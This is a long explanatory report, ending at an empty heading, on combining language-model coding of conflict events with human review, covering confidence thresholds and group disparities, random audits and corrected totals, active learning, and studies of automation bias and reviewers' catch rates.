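A single threshold may not be neutral, even though it treats equal scores equally. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues show why. They tested models that declined to answer when their confidence was low, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Earlier research had shown that models rely on misleading cues in these datasets. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these may be the patients still waiting for treatment.

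On the MultiNLI dataset, a model judged how the meanings of two sentences were related. When it declined half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model declined more cases.

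The reason is easier to see if each answer is a point on a line, with right answers to the right of zero, wrong ones to the left, and distance from zero showing the model's confidence. Raising the threshold removes the points nearest zero first. This soon removes nearly all the wrong answers in a group whose points lie mostly far to the right, but it leaves many in a group centred near zero, because many of that group's wrong answers lie far to the left. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetrical distributions, raising the threshold improves accuracy if the model was right at least half the time to begin with, and worsens it otherwise.

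All the open-weight models were right more than half the time in both Nigeria and Cameroon, so a higher threshold should help in both. But a model that is right more than half the time overall can still usually mislabel one type of event, such as looting. For those events, raising the threshold could increase the share of errors among the accepted labels.

The next table gives the accuracy gap between the two countries in percentage points, calculated from Muki and Owolabi's results at a threshold of 0.9. The last column is based on an assumed reviewer accuracy of 95% in both countries.

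| Model | Gap with no referrals | Gap among accepted cases | Gap in the finished data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.0 | 13.2 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.0 | 19.8 | 11.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.5 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.5 | 11.5 | 4.8 |

Among accepted cases, the gap widened only for Mistral, and that change could be due to chance, since there were about 200 events per country. With Mistral's threshold, people reviewed almost the same share of cases in both countries, but the accepted labels were wrong more than three times as often in Cameroon as in Nigeria.

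The gap in the finished data shrinks for every model because people complete the referred cases. Jones and colleagues measured only the answers that models gave, so their warning applies most directly to systems that drop uncertain cases. For a monitoring organisation, the outcome depends on whether its reviewers are equally accurate everywhere. If reviewers were 80% accurate in Cameroon and 95% in Nigeria, Mistral's gap in the finished data would be 14.2 points, wider than with no review.

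Jones and colleagues also found that training models to reduce the error in whichever group was doing worst helped before anyone set a threshold. These models started with similar accuracy across groups, and raising the threshold then consistently improved accuracy in the worst group. The method requires group labels during training, which is less of an obstacle here than in many other fields because conflict records already include a country and a region.

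### Separate thresholds and fairer scores

The obvious alternative to a shared threshold is a separate one for each region. In Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, three small language models answered science questions under an error limit of 10%. The groups were easy, medium and hard questions. When the mix of questions changed, a single threshold exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. (The match with the 47% for Cameroon is a coincidence.)

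In a test without that change, separate thresholds kept two of the three models within the limit in all 500 trials. With a single threshold, those two models had exceeded it in 11% and 9% of trials. But separate thresholds also reduced the share of questions the models answered, from 85% to 48% for one and from 70% to 48% for the other. For the first model, people would have to check about 370 more cases in every 1,000. On a harder set of questions, some models declined every question, and one still exceeded the limit in its worst group.

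Small regions are a problem for any such method. An organisation needs at least 29 labelled cases from a region, with no mistakes among them, to claim with 95% confidence that no more than 10% of the region's accepted labels are wrong. To make that claim for 20 regions at once, with the usual correction for repeated tests, it needs at least 57 in each. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 labelled examples and use a broader group's threshold instead. A monitoring organisation could likewise use a country's threshold for a district with few labels, although the district might be much harder to label than the country as a whole.

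Another option is to keep one threshold and change the score. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares two scores for image classifiers. One is the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, and the other is the highest raw output alone. On bird photographs, with about 80% of images accepted overall, the gap score left the least accepted group's acceptance rate 13 to 22 percentage points below average. Using the highest output alone reduced this difference to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset of objects in different settings, the same switch raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

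Sahoo and colleagues also point out that random noise makes referrals more even, simply because it makes the score less informative. An organisation whose referral rates converge should therefore check that errors haven't risen.

A region with harder cases should normally send more of them to people, so uneven referral in conflict data is not always a fault. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model that predicted pupils' answers and declined when it was unsure. With one threshold, it declined 15–18% of cases for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones. The paper does not treat this as unfair, because it found no group whose cases were declined more often than their difficulty would explain.

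### Giving risky cases a second reader

The MASAI trial tested unequal review in Swedish breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

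The final results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the figures:

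| | AI-supported group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists in the AI-supported group did 44% less reading. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the 12% drop in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the increase in the share of cancers found at screening was significant. The trial met its goal of showing that the AI-supported group did no worse.

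Unequal review can therefore match equal review with much less labour, at least in this programme. But every mammogram had at least one human reader, so MASAI does not support publishing low-risk conflict records unchecked. The score also measured the risk of cancer, not how uncertain the software's answer was. The closest equivalent in conflict monitoring would be to assign a second reader to every event that might be an attack on civilians, even when the model labels it a battle with high confidence.

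The software both chose which mammograms got a second reader and helped radiologists detect cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial can't separate the two effects. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that the trial used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. The trial did not test how to divide reviewers between places where the software works well and places where it works badly. Also, a mislabelled attack may never come to light, whereas a missed cancer usually does eventually.

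A second trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI scores to ration a scarcer resource, MRI scans. It offered places to people whose mammograms had looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and then randomly chose who was scanned, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had the scan. This is good evidence for a second look at high-risk cases that have passed a first check. Because everyone in the trial had a high score, the comparison doesn't show that the AI chose people better than another method would have.

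### Languages, surges and quiet regions

In the worked example, any reviewer could work on either region. In practice, someone who checks French reports may be unable to read Hausa. Suppose B's reviewers took 15 minutes over each case from A and fixed only half the errors. They would fix 0.8 errors an hour in A, compared with 2.7 in B, so moving them would make sense only if an error in A counted more than three times as much as one in B. In the short term, the organisation can often choose only how each language team spends its own hours. The division between regions depends mostly on whom it hires, which it has to decide months ahead.

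Facebook's record in Myanmar shows what can happen when a company is slow to hire reviewers for a region at risk. Reuters reported in 2018 that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking content reviewer in 2014 and added a second in early 2015, when it already had millions of users in the country. In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, and UN investigators later criticised Facebook's response to hate speech as slow and ineffective. By mid-2018 a contractor had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar. In 2021 Reuters reported a similar gap in Ethiopia, citing internal documents showing that Facebook had lacked software to detect hate speech in Amharic and Oromo.

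Moderation differs from event coding because a post can help to incite an attack, while an event record describes one afterwards. But in both, the size of the queue is a poor guide to need if few people or programs can read the language. An organisation should also use signs of risk that don't depend on its own queue, such as a collapsed ceasefire, a disputed election or warnings from local groups, and recruit reviewers before reports arrive.

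Violence also comes in surges. In another invented case, a team has 40 hours a week and normally needs 35. Fighting raises the need to 60 hours a week for three weeks, which leaves a backlog of 60 hours. With five spare hours a week, the team would take 12 weeks to clear it. Overtime, reviewers on call or a reserve of hours would shorten the delay. Until the team catches up, it can first check the records where an error would do the most harm and publish the rest marked as provisional and unreviewed. A surge is a bad time to shorten the queue by accepting more of the model's answers without review, because new fighting often brings groups and tactics that the model hasn't seen.

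Quiet regions need a minimum amount of review, including some cases the model was confident about. Without it, the organisation wouldn't notice if the model got worse there. A region may also look quiet only because a radio station has closed or phone lines are down. Outsiders are less likely to spot a mistake where the press pays little attention. By Nemkova's count, Ukraine had more than 14 times as many English-language articles per recorded event as Myanmar, though local-language reporting may fill part of that gap. If a model is wrong 10% of the time, 30 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, so even a small team can watch for serious failures in many regions.

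### When to raise or lower review

Dividing review hours well requires an up-to-date measurement of each region's difficulty, because updating the model can change the workload even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version of a mammography model. The newer one gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. Similarly, an update that improves a conflict model on average may not help in the regions that need it.

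A schedule can set these decisions out in advance. The numbers below are illustrative starting points and would need testing.

| What happens | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| It starts work in a region, or changes the model, prompt or codebook | A person approves every record until at least 100 have trusted labels |
| A new armed group or weapon appears, or a major source closes | It doubles review in that region and measures difficulty again within a month |
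| The queue grows to 1.5 times its monthly average | It uses reserve hours and checks possible attacks on civilians first |
| Random checks find twice the expected number of errors | It refers more cases at once and looks for a shared cause |
| Two quarterly measurements in a row meet the accuracy target | It cuts review by a quarter, but never below the region's minimum |
| Reports from an active region suddenly stop | It contacts local sources and keeps the reviewers in place |

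Some triggers will go off by chance. If a model's true error rate in a region is 10%, a check of 50 records will find five errors on average, but it will find ten or more about 2.5% of the time. Across 20 such regions, the chance of at least one false alarm in each round of checks is about 39%. A false alarm adds some hours of review, while a false all-clear can leave months of wrong records in the data, so the schedule adds review after one bad result but requires two good ones before reducing it.

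## Random audits and corrected totals

An organisation that reviews only flagged cases learns nothing about the records it publishes unchecked. To measure how often the whole system is wrong, people have to check a random sample of all records, including ones the model was sure about. The organisation can also use these checks to correct its published totals, even if most individual records stay as the model left them.

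### What flagged cases leave out

When Mistral's threshold in Cameroon was 0.9, about 205 of the 470 flagged cases per 1,000 were wrong. That is 44%, well above the model's overall error rate of about 30%. Another 100 or so errors were among the 530 accepted cases, which no reviewer would have seen. If a new militia appeared and those 100 errors became 200, the reviewers' figures would not change. A random check of 50 accepted records would find nine or ten errors before the increase and about 19 after it.

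*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) uses the term "low confidence sampling" for having people label only the cases with the lowest confidence scores. Labeling more of those cases would still miss the errors a model makes with high confidence. Software can monitor for signs that a model's performance has shifted, but *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that such software can't measure how much worse the model has become without new labels.

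### Drawing the sample

An audit of published records could work like this:

1. Staff list every record from the period with its region, main actor, model label and confidence score.
2. They divide the list into groups by region, actor and label.
3. They draw records at random within each group and note the chance that each record had of selection.
4. A coder who has not seen the model's label codes each record from the original reports.
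5. Staff compare the two labels and count each kind of error separately.

The coder works without seeing the model's label because it can influence their own. They need the original reports because a summary written by the model may already contain the mistake. It also helps to mix audit cases into the coder's normal work so that these cases get no more care than usual.

Records have to be grouped by the model's label, because the correct label isn't known before the audit. The groups also can't be too narrow. Five regions, two kinds of actor and three event types make 30 groups, and auditing 30 records from each would take 900 audits. Even then, three errors among a group's 30 records would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Most organisations will have to combine groups or collect audits for several months to get useful estimates.

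### Sharing audits between regions

Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, divides a fixed number of audits so as to measure the overall error rate as precisely as possible. It assumes that every audit costs the same. Each region's share is proportional to:

Number of events × standard deviation of the error indicator

The error indicator is 1 if the model's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the error rate is p, the indicator's standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)).

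Suppose two regions have 1,000 events each, with error rates of 30% and 5%, and the organisation can afford 400 audits.

| | Harder region | Easier region |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Error rate | 30% | 5% |
| Standard deviation | √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.458 | √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.218 |
| Share of audits | 458 ÷ 676 = 68% | 218 ÷ 676 = 32% |
| Audits | 271 | 129 |

The harder region has six times the error rate but gets only about twice the audits. If the organisation split its audits equally between the regions, it would need about 450 to measure the overall error rate with the same precision, only about 50 more than with the formula.

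Allocating random audits to correct totals is a different problem from deciding where reviewers can correct the most errors. A region where the model is wrong 90% of the time gets as many audits as a region of equal size where it is wrong 10% of the time, because both rates are equally easy to measure. Reviewers trying to fix records would start with the first region.

The formula also needs error rates that the organisation doesn't have yet. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) handles a similar problem in estimating the views of different demographic groups. Its method collects a first batch of human labels at random, predicts which groups the model gets most wrong, and sends more of the remaining work to those groups, updating the predictions after each batch. A monitoring organisation could do the same with regions, but it should set a minimum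 number of audits for each one. If 20 pilot checks found no errors in a region, the formula would give that region no further audits, although its true error rate could easily be 10%.

### Looking for bias against one actor

Detecting a difference in error rates between actors takes many more audits than most people would guess. Suppose that, among events that were not attacks on civilians, the model wrongly labels 10% of the rebels' events as such attacks, but only 5% of the army's. The table shows how many events per side an organisation would have to audit to have an 80% chance of detecting this five-point gap at the usual 5% significance level.

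| Error rates for the two actors | Audits for each actor |
|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,370 |

Larger gaps take far fewer audits to find. If the rates were 5% and 25%, about 50 audits for each actor would be enough. That 20-point gap is close to the one in Nigeria, where Mistral's recognition rate was 22.5 points lower for attacks by state forces.

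Checking whether a model misses one side's attacks on civilians is harder, because only real attacks count towards the sample. About 60 of the 1,000 Nigerian events that Muki and Owolabi used were probably attacks on civilians by state forces. At that rate, an organisation would have to audit about 7,200 random records to find 430 such attacks. It can avoid much of this work by checking a larger share of the records that involve soldiers and that the model labelled "battle", because these include every army attack that the model mistook for a battle. It then has to give those records less weight when it calculates an overall rate, because they are overrepresented in the sample.

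### Reports that the filter discards

An audit of published records can't find an event that the software discarded, so reviewers also need separate random samples of the reports it rejected as irrelevant or as duplicates.

Suppose a filter discards 50,000 reports in a month. Staff read a random sample of 500 and find five that describe political violence. This 1% rate suggests that the filter dropped about 500 relevant reports. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 160 to 1,160, and several of the reports may concern the same event. But it would show that the filter needs attention, which checks on the published data could not do.

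Filters can miss many relevant events. In *Deep Active Learning for Data Mining from Conflict Text Corpora*, Croicu (2024) built a filter that looked for words about elections close to words about violence. It could find at most about 48% of the relevant events unless it accepted every article. He designed it as a rough first step, and he warned about filtering twice in this way, because UCDP had already used a keyword search to gather the articles.

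Reading 500 reports to find five is slow. Staff can sample more of the reports that only just failed the filter, as long as every discarded report still has some chance of being selected.

### Events that no source reported

Even if people checked every record and every discarded report, they would not find an attack that no source reported. To detect such omissions, the organisation has to compare its data with evidence it did not use to compile them.

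Local sources often record violence that broader sources miss. Demarest and Langer describe a dataset on Pakistan, built from national newspapers, that recorded more incidents of political violence than datasets using Factiva, a news database that relies heavily on international agencies. In Indonesia, researchers found more violent incidents in district newspapers than in provincial ones. Sources also miss events unevenly across regions. In both Pakistan and Nigeria, the choice of sources changed which parts of the country appeared most violent.

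Local partners can keep their own lists of attacks, including some that newspapers miss, and hospitals, mortuaries or burial committees may have records of deaths. Suppose an organisation has recorded 120 attacks in a district and local monitors have independently listed 50. If 30 of the 50 also appear in the organisation's data, its data probably contain about 60% of all attacks. That suggests a total of about 200 (120 ÷ 0.6), of which the organisation has missed about 80.

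This calculation, known as capture-recapture, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an attack more likely to be on the other. That assumption is often false in conflict zones. Journalists and local monitors may both depend on mobile phones, so both will miss attacks in villages without coverage, and the true total will be above 200. Matching the lists also takes care, because an attack recorded with two dates or two spellings of a village's name can look like two attacks. The comparison is still worth making, but it is safer to treat the result as a minimum than as an exact count.

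### Correcting a monthly total

Once people have checked a random sample, they can use the errors they found to correct the total for all records:

Corrected total = model's total + sum of [(human label − model label) ÷ chance of selection]

The sum covers only the audited records. In a count of attacks on civilians, a label is 1 if the event is such an attack and 0 if it isn't.

In a hypothetical month, a model codes 5,000 events and labels 1,100 of them as attacks on civilians. Auditors check 500 of the 5,000 events at random, so each event has a 10% chance of selection.

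1. The auditors find 30 events that the model wrongly labelled as attacks and 10 attacks that it missed.
2. In this sample, the model therefore counted 20 attacks too many.
3. Each audited event stands for 10 events, so the model counted about 200 too many over the month.
4. The corrected total is 1,100 − 200 = 900.

The 95% confidence interval is about 780 to 1,020, which excludes the model's figure of 1,100. The auditors could also have ignored the model and multiplied the 90 attacks in their sample by 10. This gives the same estimate of 900, but with a wider interval of about 740 to 1,060. Without the model, they would have to check about 860 events to match the precision of the corrected total, so the model's labels are useful even though the model is biased.

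This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method that combines a small set of human labels with a model's predictions for everything else. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method, design-based supervised learning. It first trains a second model on the human labels to predict the right answer from the language model's label and other information, such as the region. It then corrects those predictions with the same kind of formula. The method also works for regressions, such as estimating whether attacks on civilians are more common after a change of commander.

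Both methods depend on how the organisation chooses records for review. Egami and colleagues require every record to have a known, nonzero chance of selection. If people review only flagged cases, records the AI codes confidently have no chance of selection, and no formula can recover the missing information. Adding even a small random sample of accepted records solves this. Flagged cases that people always review then count once each, while an accepted record with a 5% chance of selection counts 20 times.

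Egami and colleagues tested the correction on existing collections of about 500 labelled texts. They used 100 human labels to estimate what share of the texts belonged to each category. The error columns give the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Error, model alone | Error, 100 human labels alone | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 77.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
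| Emotion | 70.3% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Power | 60.8% | 26.6 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

The correction helped greatly with misinformation. For power, the model was so poor that its labels added almost nothing to the human ones. For emotion, the uncorrected estimate was slightly closer to the truth on average, because correcting with only 100 labels added noise. But an analyst using the uncorrected estimate would have been overconfident, since only 67% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value, compared with 94% after correction.

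Random audits and corrected totals are needed even when a model is highly accurate. In a simulated regression by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

Correcting the total does not correct the individual records. In the invented month, the model made about 400 errors and the auditors found and fixed 40. An aid agency that looked up a particular village could still find one of the remaining 360 or so. The organisation should therefore publish the corrected total, with its confidence interval, next to the raw one and explain that the two will not match. The corrected total also includes the effects of the auditors' own mistakes, including any the model also makes.

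### Checking uncertain cases more often

If auditors select every record with the same probability, they will spend much of their time confirming labels that were obviously right. Several newer methods select uncertain cases more often and use the known selection probabilities to correct the resulting distortion. The best selection probability for each record is proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. This rule is similar but not identical to Neyman allocation, and would give 284 and 116 audits for the two regions in the earlier example.

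Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, ask a language model for a label and then for the probability that the label is right. As human labels come in, a second model learns how those probabilities relate to actual errors, and its predictions are used to choose which cases humans label next. In studies of politeness, political stance and media bias, this reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25%. The language model's confidence predicted its accuracy well in all three. The method may save fewer labels on conflict data, since Llama's confidence scores in Cameroon were nearly useless for finding errors.

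Poor uncertainty scores can make this approach worse than random sampling. Suppose records with low uncertainty scores have a 2% chance of selection. Each error the auditors find among them then changes the corrected total by 50 events, so the result depends heavily on whether they happen to find one error or two. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) reports this problem in a survey of American voters. The model was trained on little data, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and favouring uncertain cases gave noisier estimates than random sampling.

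Their solution is to mix the two. If random sampling would give every record a 10% chance of being checked, an even mix raises the chance for confident records from 2% to 6%, so an error among them counts about 17 times instead of 50. They estimate the best mix from predicted errors and allow for those predictions being wrong. In the voter survey, the mixed sample gave a more precise estimate than either alternative. Confidence intervals from all three kinds of sample contained the true value about as often as they should have. Poor scores therefore make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

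*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* describes a 2024 version of prediction-powered inference that adjusts how much it relies on the model in each part of the data. This can help considerably if the model is better in some parts than in others, and conflict monitors could use it to adjust by region. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites a 2025 extension that also calculates how many human labels to collect, whereas earlier versions took the budget as given.

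Another danger is stopping an audit as soon as the result looks good. A standard 95% confidence interval assumes that the auditors fixed the sample size in advance. If they check the result every day and stop on a favourable one, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which stay valid no matter when the auditors stop. An organisation without a statistician can get the same protection by deciding the number of audits beforehand and sticking to it.

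### Review that measures and review that retrains

People can also label cases to improve the model. In a method called active learning, the software picks the cases it classifies with the least confidence, a person labels them, and the model trains on those labels before the software picks more. The labels may be excellent for training, but they are a poor measure of accuracy because they come mostly from the hardest cases.

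Croicu ran an early test of active learning on conflict data, searching UCDP's texts for two rare kinds of event: electoral violence and attacks on religious targets. Researchers had already coded both by hand, so he could simulate the annotator by looking up their answers. The model trained first on 200 articles and then on batches of 50, 100 or 200. It stopped improving after about six or seven rounds.

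Croicu claims that this reduces human annotation by as much as 99%, which is fair for training alone. The models for religious attacks were trained on 700 to 1,400 articles and did almost as well as one trained on the full collection of 193,114. Their average precision, which summarises the trade-off between precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the model trained on the full collection. At Croicu's estimate of 50 articles an hour, labelling 1,400 takes 28 hours.

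Producing a reliable dataset would take more work. To find 75% of the religious attacks, the model had to select 3,203 articles, fewer than half of which were relevant. A person would need to read them all to remove the irrelevant ones. Including the training articles, that is still only about 2% of the collection. For electoral violence, the model had to select about 39,000 articles to find 75% of the events, so people would read more than a fifth of the collection. Croicu explains that researchers had often coded these events using knowledge that wasn't in the article, such as that a campaign was under way.

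Simulated annotators also never get tired or disagree with the reference labels, so real ones would probably do somewhat worse.

Croicu measured accuracy on a random 20% of the data that the model never trained on, which is the right way to do it. In practice, nobody would have those labels. He suggests testing on 50 to 100 articles chosen with the help of the keyword scores, but this would exclude every article with a score of zero. For electoral violence, the test could then miss about half of the events.

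Organisations have had less need for new training labels since 2024. Open-weight models can classify events without any, although not very accurately, and Muki and Owolabi trained their domain-adapted models on records that ACLED had already coded. An organisation that can use either approach may benefit more from using new human labels to measure errors than to train a model. Active learning remains useful for rare categories that nobody has coded before.

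An organisation can sometimes use the same labels to audit a model and to retrain it, if it recorded each case's chance of selection and every case had some chance of being selected. But the old audit doesn't measure the retrained model. The organisation needs a fresh random sample for that, because a model usually does better on cases it has trained on than on new ones.

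## Whether reviewers catch the errors put before them

The worked example of regions A and B assumed that reviewers had a catch rate of 80% in one region and 90% in the other. The catch rate is the share of the model's errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. Nobody appears to have published a catch rate for conflict event data. In one experiment with radiologists, it ranged from about 20% to 46%. Reviewers seem to do better when they have information that the machine lacks and the freedom to act on it.

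The catch rate is easy to confuse with how often reviewers accept the model's labels. Suppose a model labels 100 events and gets 20 wrong. One reviewer changes 16 labels, correcting 12 errors and introducing 4. A second reviewer also changes 16 labels, all of which were right. Both accepted 84% of the labels, so an organisation that logs only acceptances can't tell them apart. But the first has a catch rate of 60% and raises accuracy from 80% to 88%, while the second has a catch rate of zero and lowers accuracy to 64%.

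### Expert coders with and without suggestions

The closest evidence comes from the Global Terrorism Database, which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from news reports of attacks by non-state groups. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, affected the work of the database's own coders. All the coders had at least a master's degree and a background in studying terrorism or political violence.

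The work has two stages. In the first, staff sort news documents into sets, each about a single event. Experts made 371 sets from documents published in February 2022, and the best automated method reproduced 203 of them exactly. In the second stage, coders fill in details of each event. For the experiment, they coded nine details, including the location, the perpetrator, the type of attack and the number of people killed, for 212 sets. Only some coders could see the model's suggestions.

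| Who built the set of documents | Seconds without suggestions | Seconds with suggestions | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and the model built the same set | 220 | 173 | 21% |
| Experts | 271 | 260 | 4% |
| The model | 233 | 175 | 25% |

The paper reports a 25% saving, which matches only the last row. Many of the model-built sets were invalid, so coders could deal with them quickly. On the expert-built sets, which are closest to the database's normal practice, suggestions saved 11 seconds.

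Gu and colleagues measured quality by agreement between coders, which was higher when the coders had the model's suggestions. But two coders also agree when they accept the same wrong suggestion. For example, the model tended to label attacks that killed a politician with a bomb as bombings, but the database's codebook counts them as assassinations.

Coders used the model's suggestion for the country 92% of the time and for the exact location 40% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the overall rate as 60%, but its main text gives it as two-thirds. Coders who hadn't seen the suggestions matched the model's answer just over 55% of the time. The suggestions may therefore have changed some answers, but the published results don't show how many of those changes were improvements. They also don't show how many wrong suggestions coders rejected, so the study provides no catch rate.

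One kind of mistake in the study, an invented value, looks especially hard to catch. When the documents didn't contain a detail, such as the number of wounded, the correct answer was "not available". Most of the models that Gu and colleagues tested recognised only about a quarter of these gaps and invented a value for the rest. A reviewer can confirm a genuine figure by finding one sentence, but has to read every document in the set to reject an invented one.

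### When people see the machine's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other available evidence contradicts it. The clearest measurement of how it affects the share of errors reviewers catch comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

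| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate, which more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group missed over half of the wrong suggestions. With only 27 participants and 12 wrong suggestions, the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between the two columns is far too large to be due to chance. Event coders have one advantage over these radiologists, because reports often state who was armed and who died, so coders can check those facts directly.

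Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 2025) had 410 crowdworkers make more than 7,000 text annotations, with or without suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make the work faster, but they made people more confident, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. The tasks were subjective, with more than one reasonable answer, so the experiment couldn't measure how often reviewers catch errors.

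When Schroeder and colleagues scored models against labels from people who had seen the models' suggestions, the models appeared to perform better. Suppose a model is 80% accurate, and reviewers correct half of its errors and introduce none. The reviewed labels will match the model's on 90% of records. An organisation that measured the model's accuracy against these labels would conclude that it was 90% accurate, and might then cut back on review.

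Knowledge of AI also affects how people respond to its advice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, then gave them a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and let them change their answers. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public and could not look for more evidence, so the results are a weak guide to how a trained analyst would behave.

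Task design can discourage people from correcting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an image-annotation task with AI suggestions. Requiring some participants to correct the mistakes they flagged made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who favoured it. Payments for good performance made little difference. In most review software, accepting a record takes one click and changing it takes several, so reviewers have the same incentive to accept errors.

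People may also check less as they get used to a system. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

### When people overruled the machine

Some reviewers notice when a machine is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For some time, the system miscalculated some of the scores because of a technical fault. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

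Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the callers and could look up a family's records, so they had other grounds for judging the risk. Because these were experienced workers making real decisions, the study is better evidence about professional review than most laboratory experiments. However, even a correctly calculated score is only a prediction, so the researchers couldn't be sure which decisions were right.

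Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found little automation bias among public officials. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants who read a prediction that conflicted with other evidence were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. This rules out much greater trust in algorithms than in experts, but it doesn't show that participants were good at spotting bad advice, since they could have trusted both too much.

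The third experiment tested civil servants soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The civil servants may therefore have been unusually wary. This would fit Beck and colleagues' finding about sceptics, and it suggests that examples of real failures could help in training.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. For conflict data, this favours sending reviewers the kinds of event that they judge more accurately than the model does, such as looting for a reviewer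 who knows ACLED's rules.

The difference between Allegheny's hotline staff and the radiologists probably has several causes, which no study has separated. Both groups had professional training, but the hotline staff had a second source of information, while the radiologists saw the same image that the AI had supposedly analysed. A reviewer who reads only the article the model was given is in the radiologists' position. A reviewer who can phone a contact in the district, or who knows that the local militia has no heavy weapons, is closer to the hotline staff's. Either reviewer also needs time to use what they know and the authority to change the record.

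### Errors that repeat

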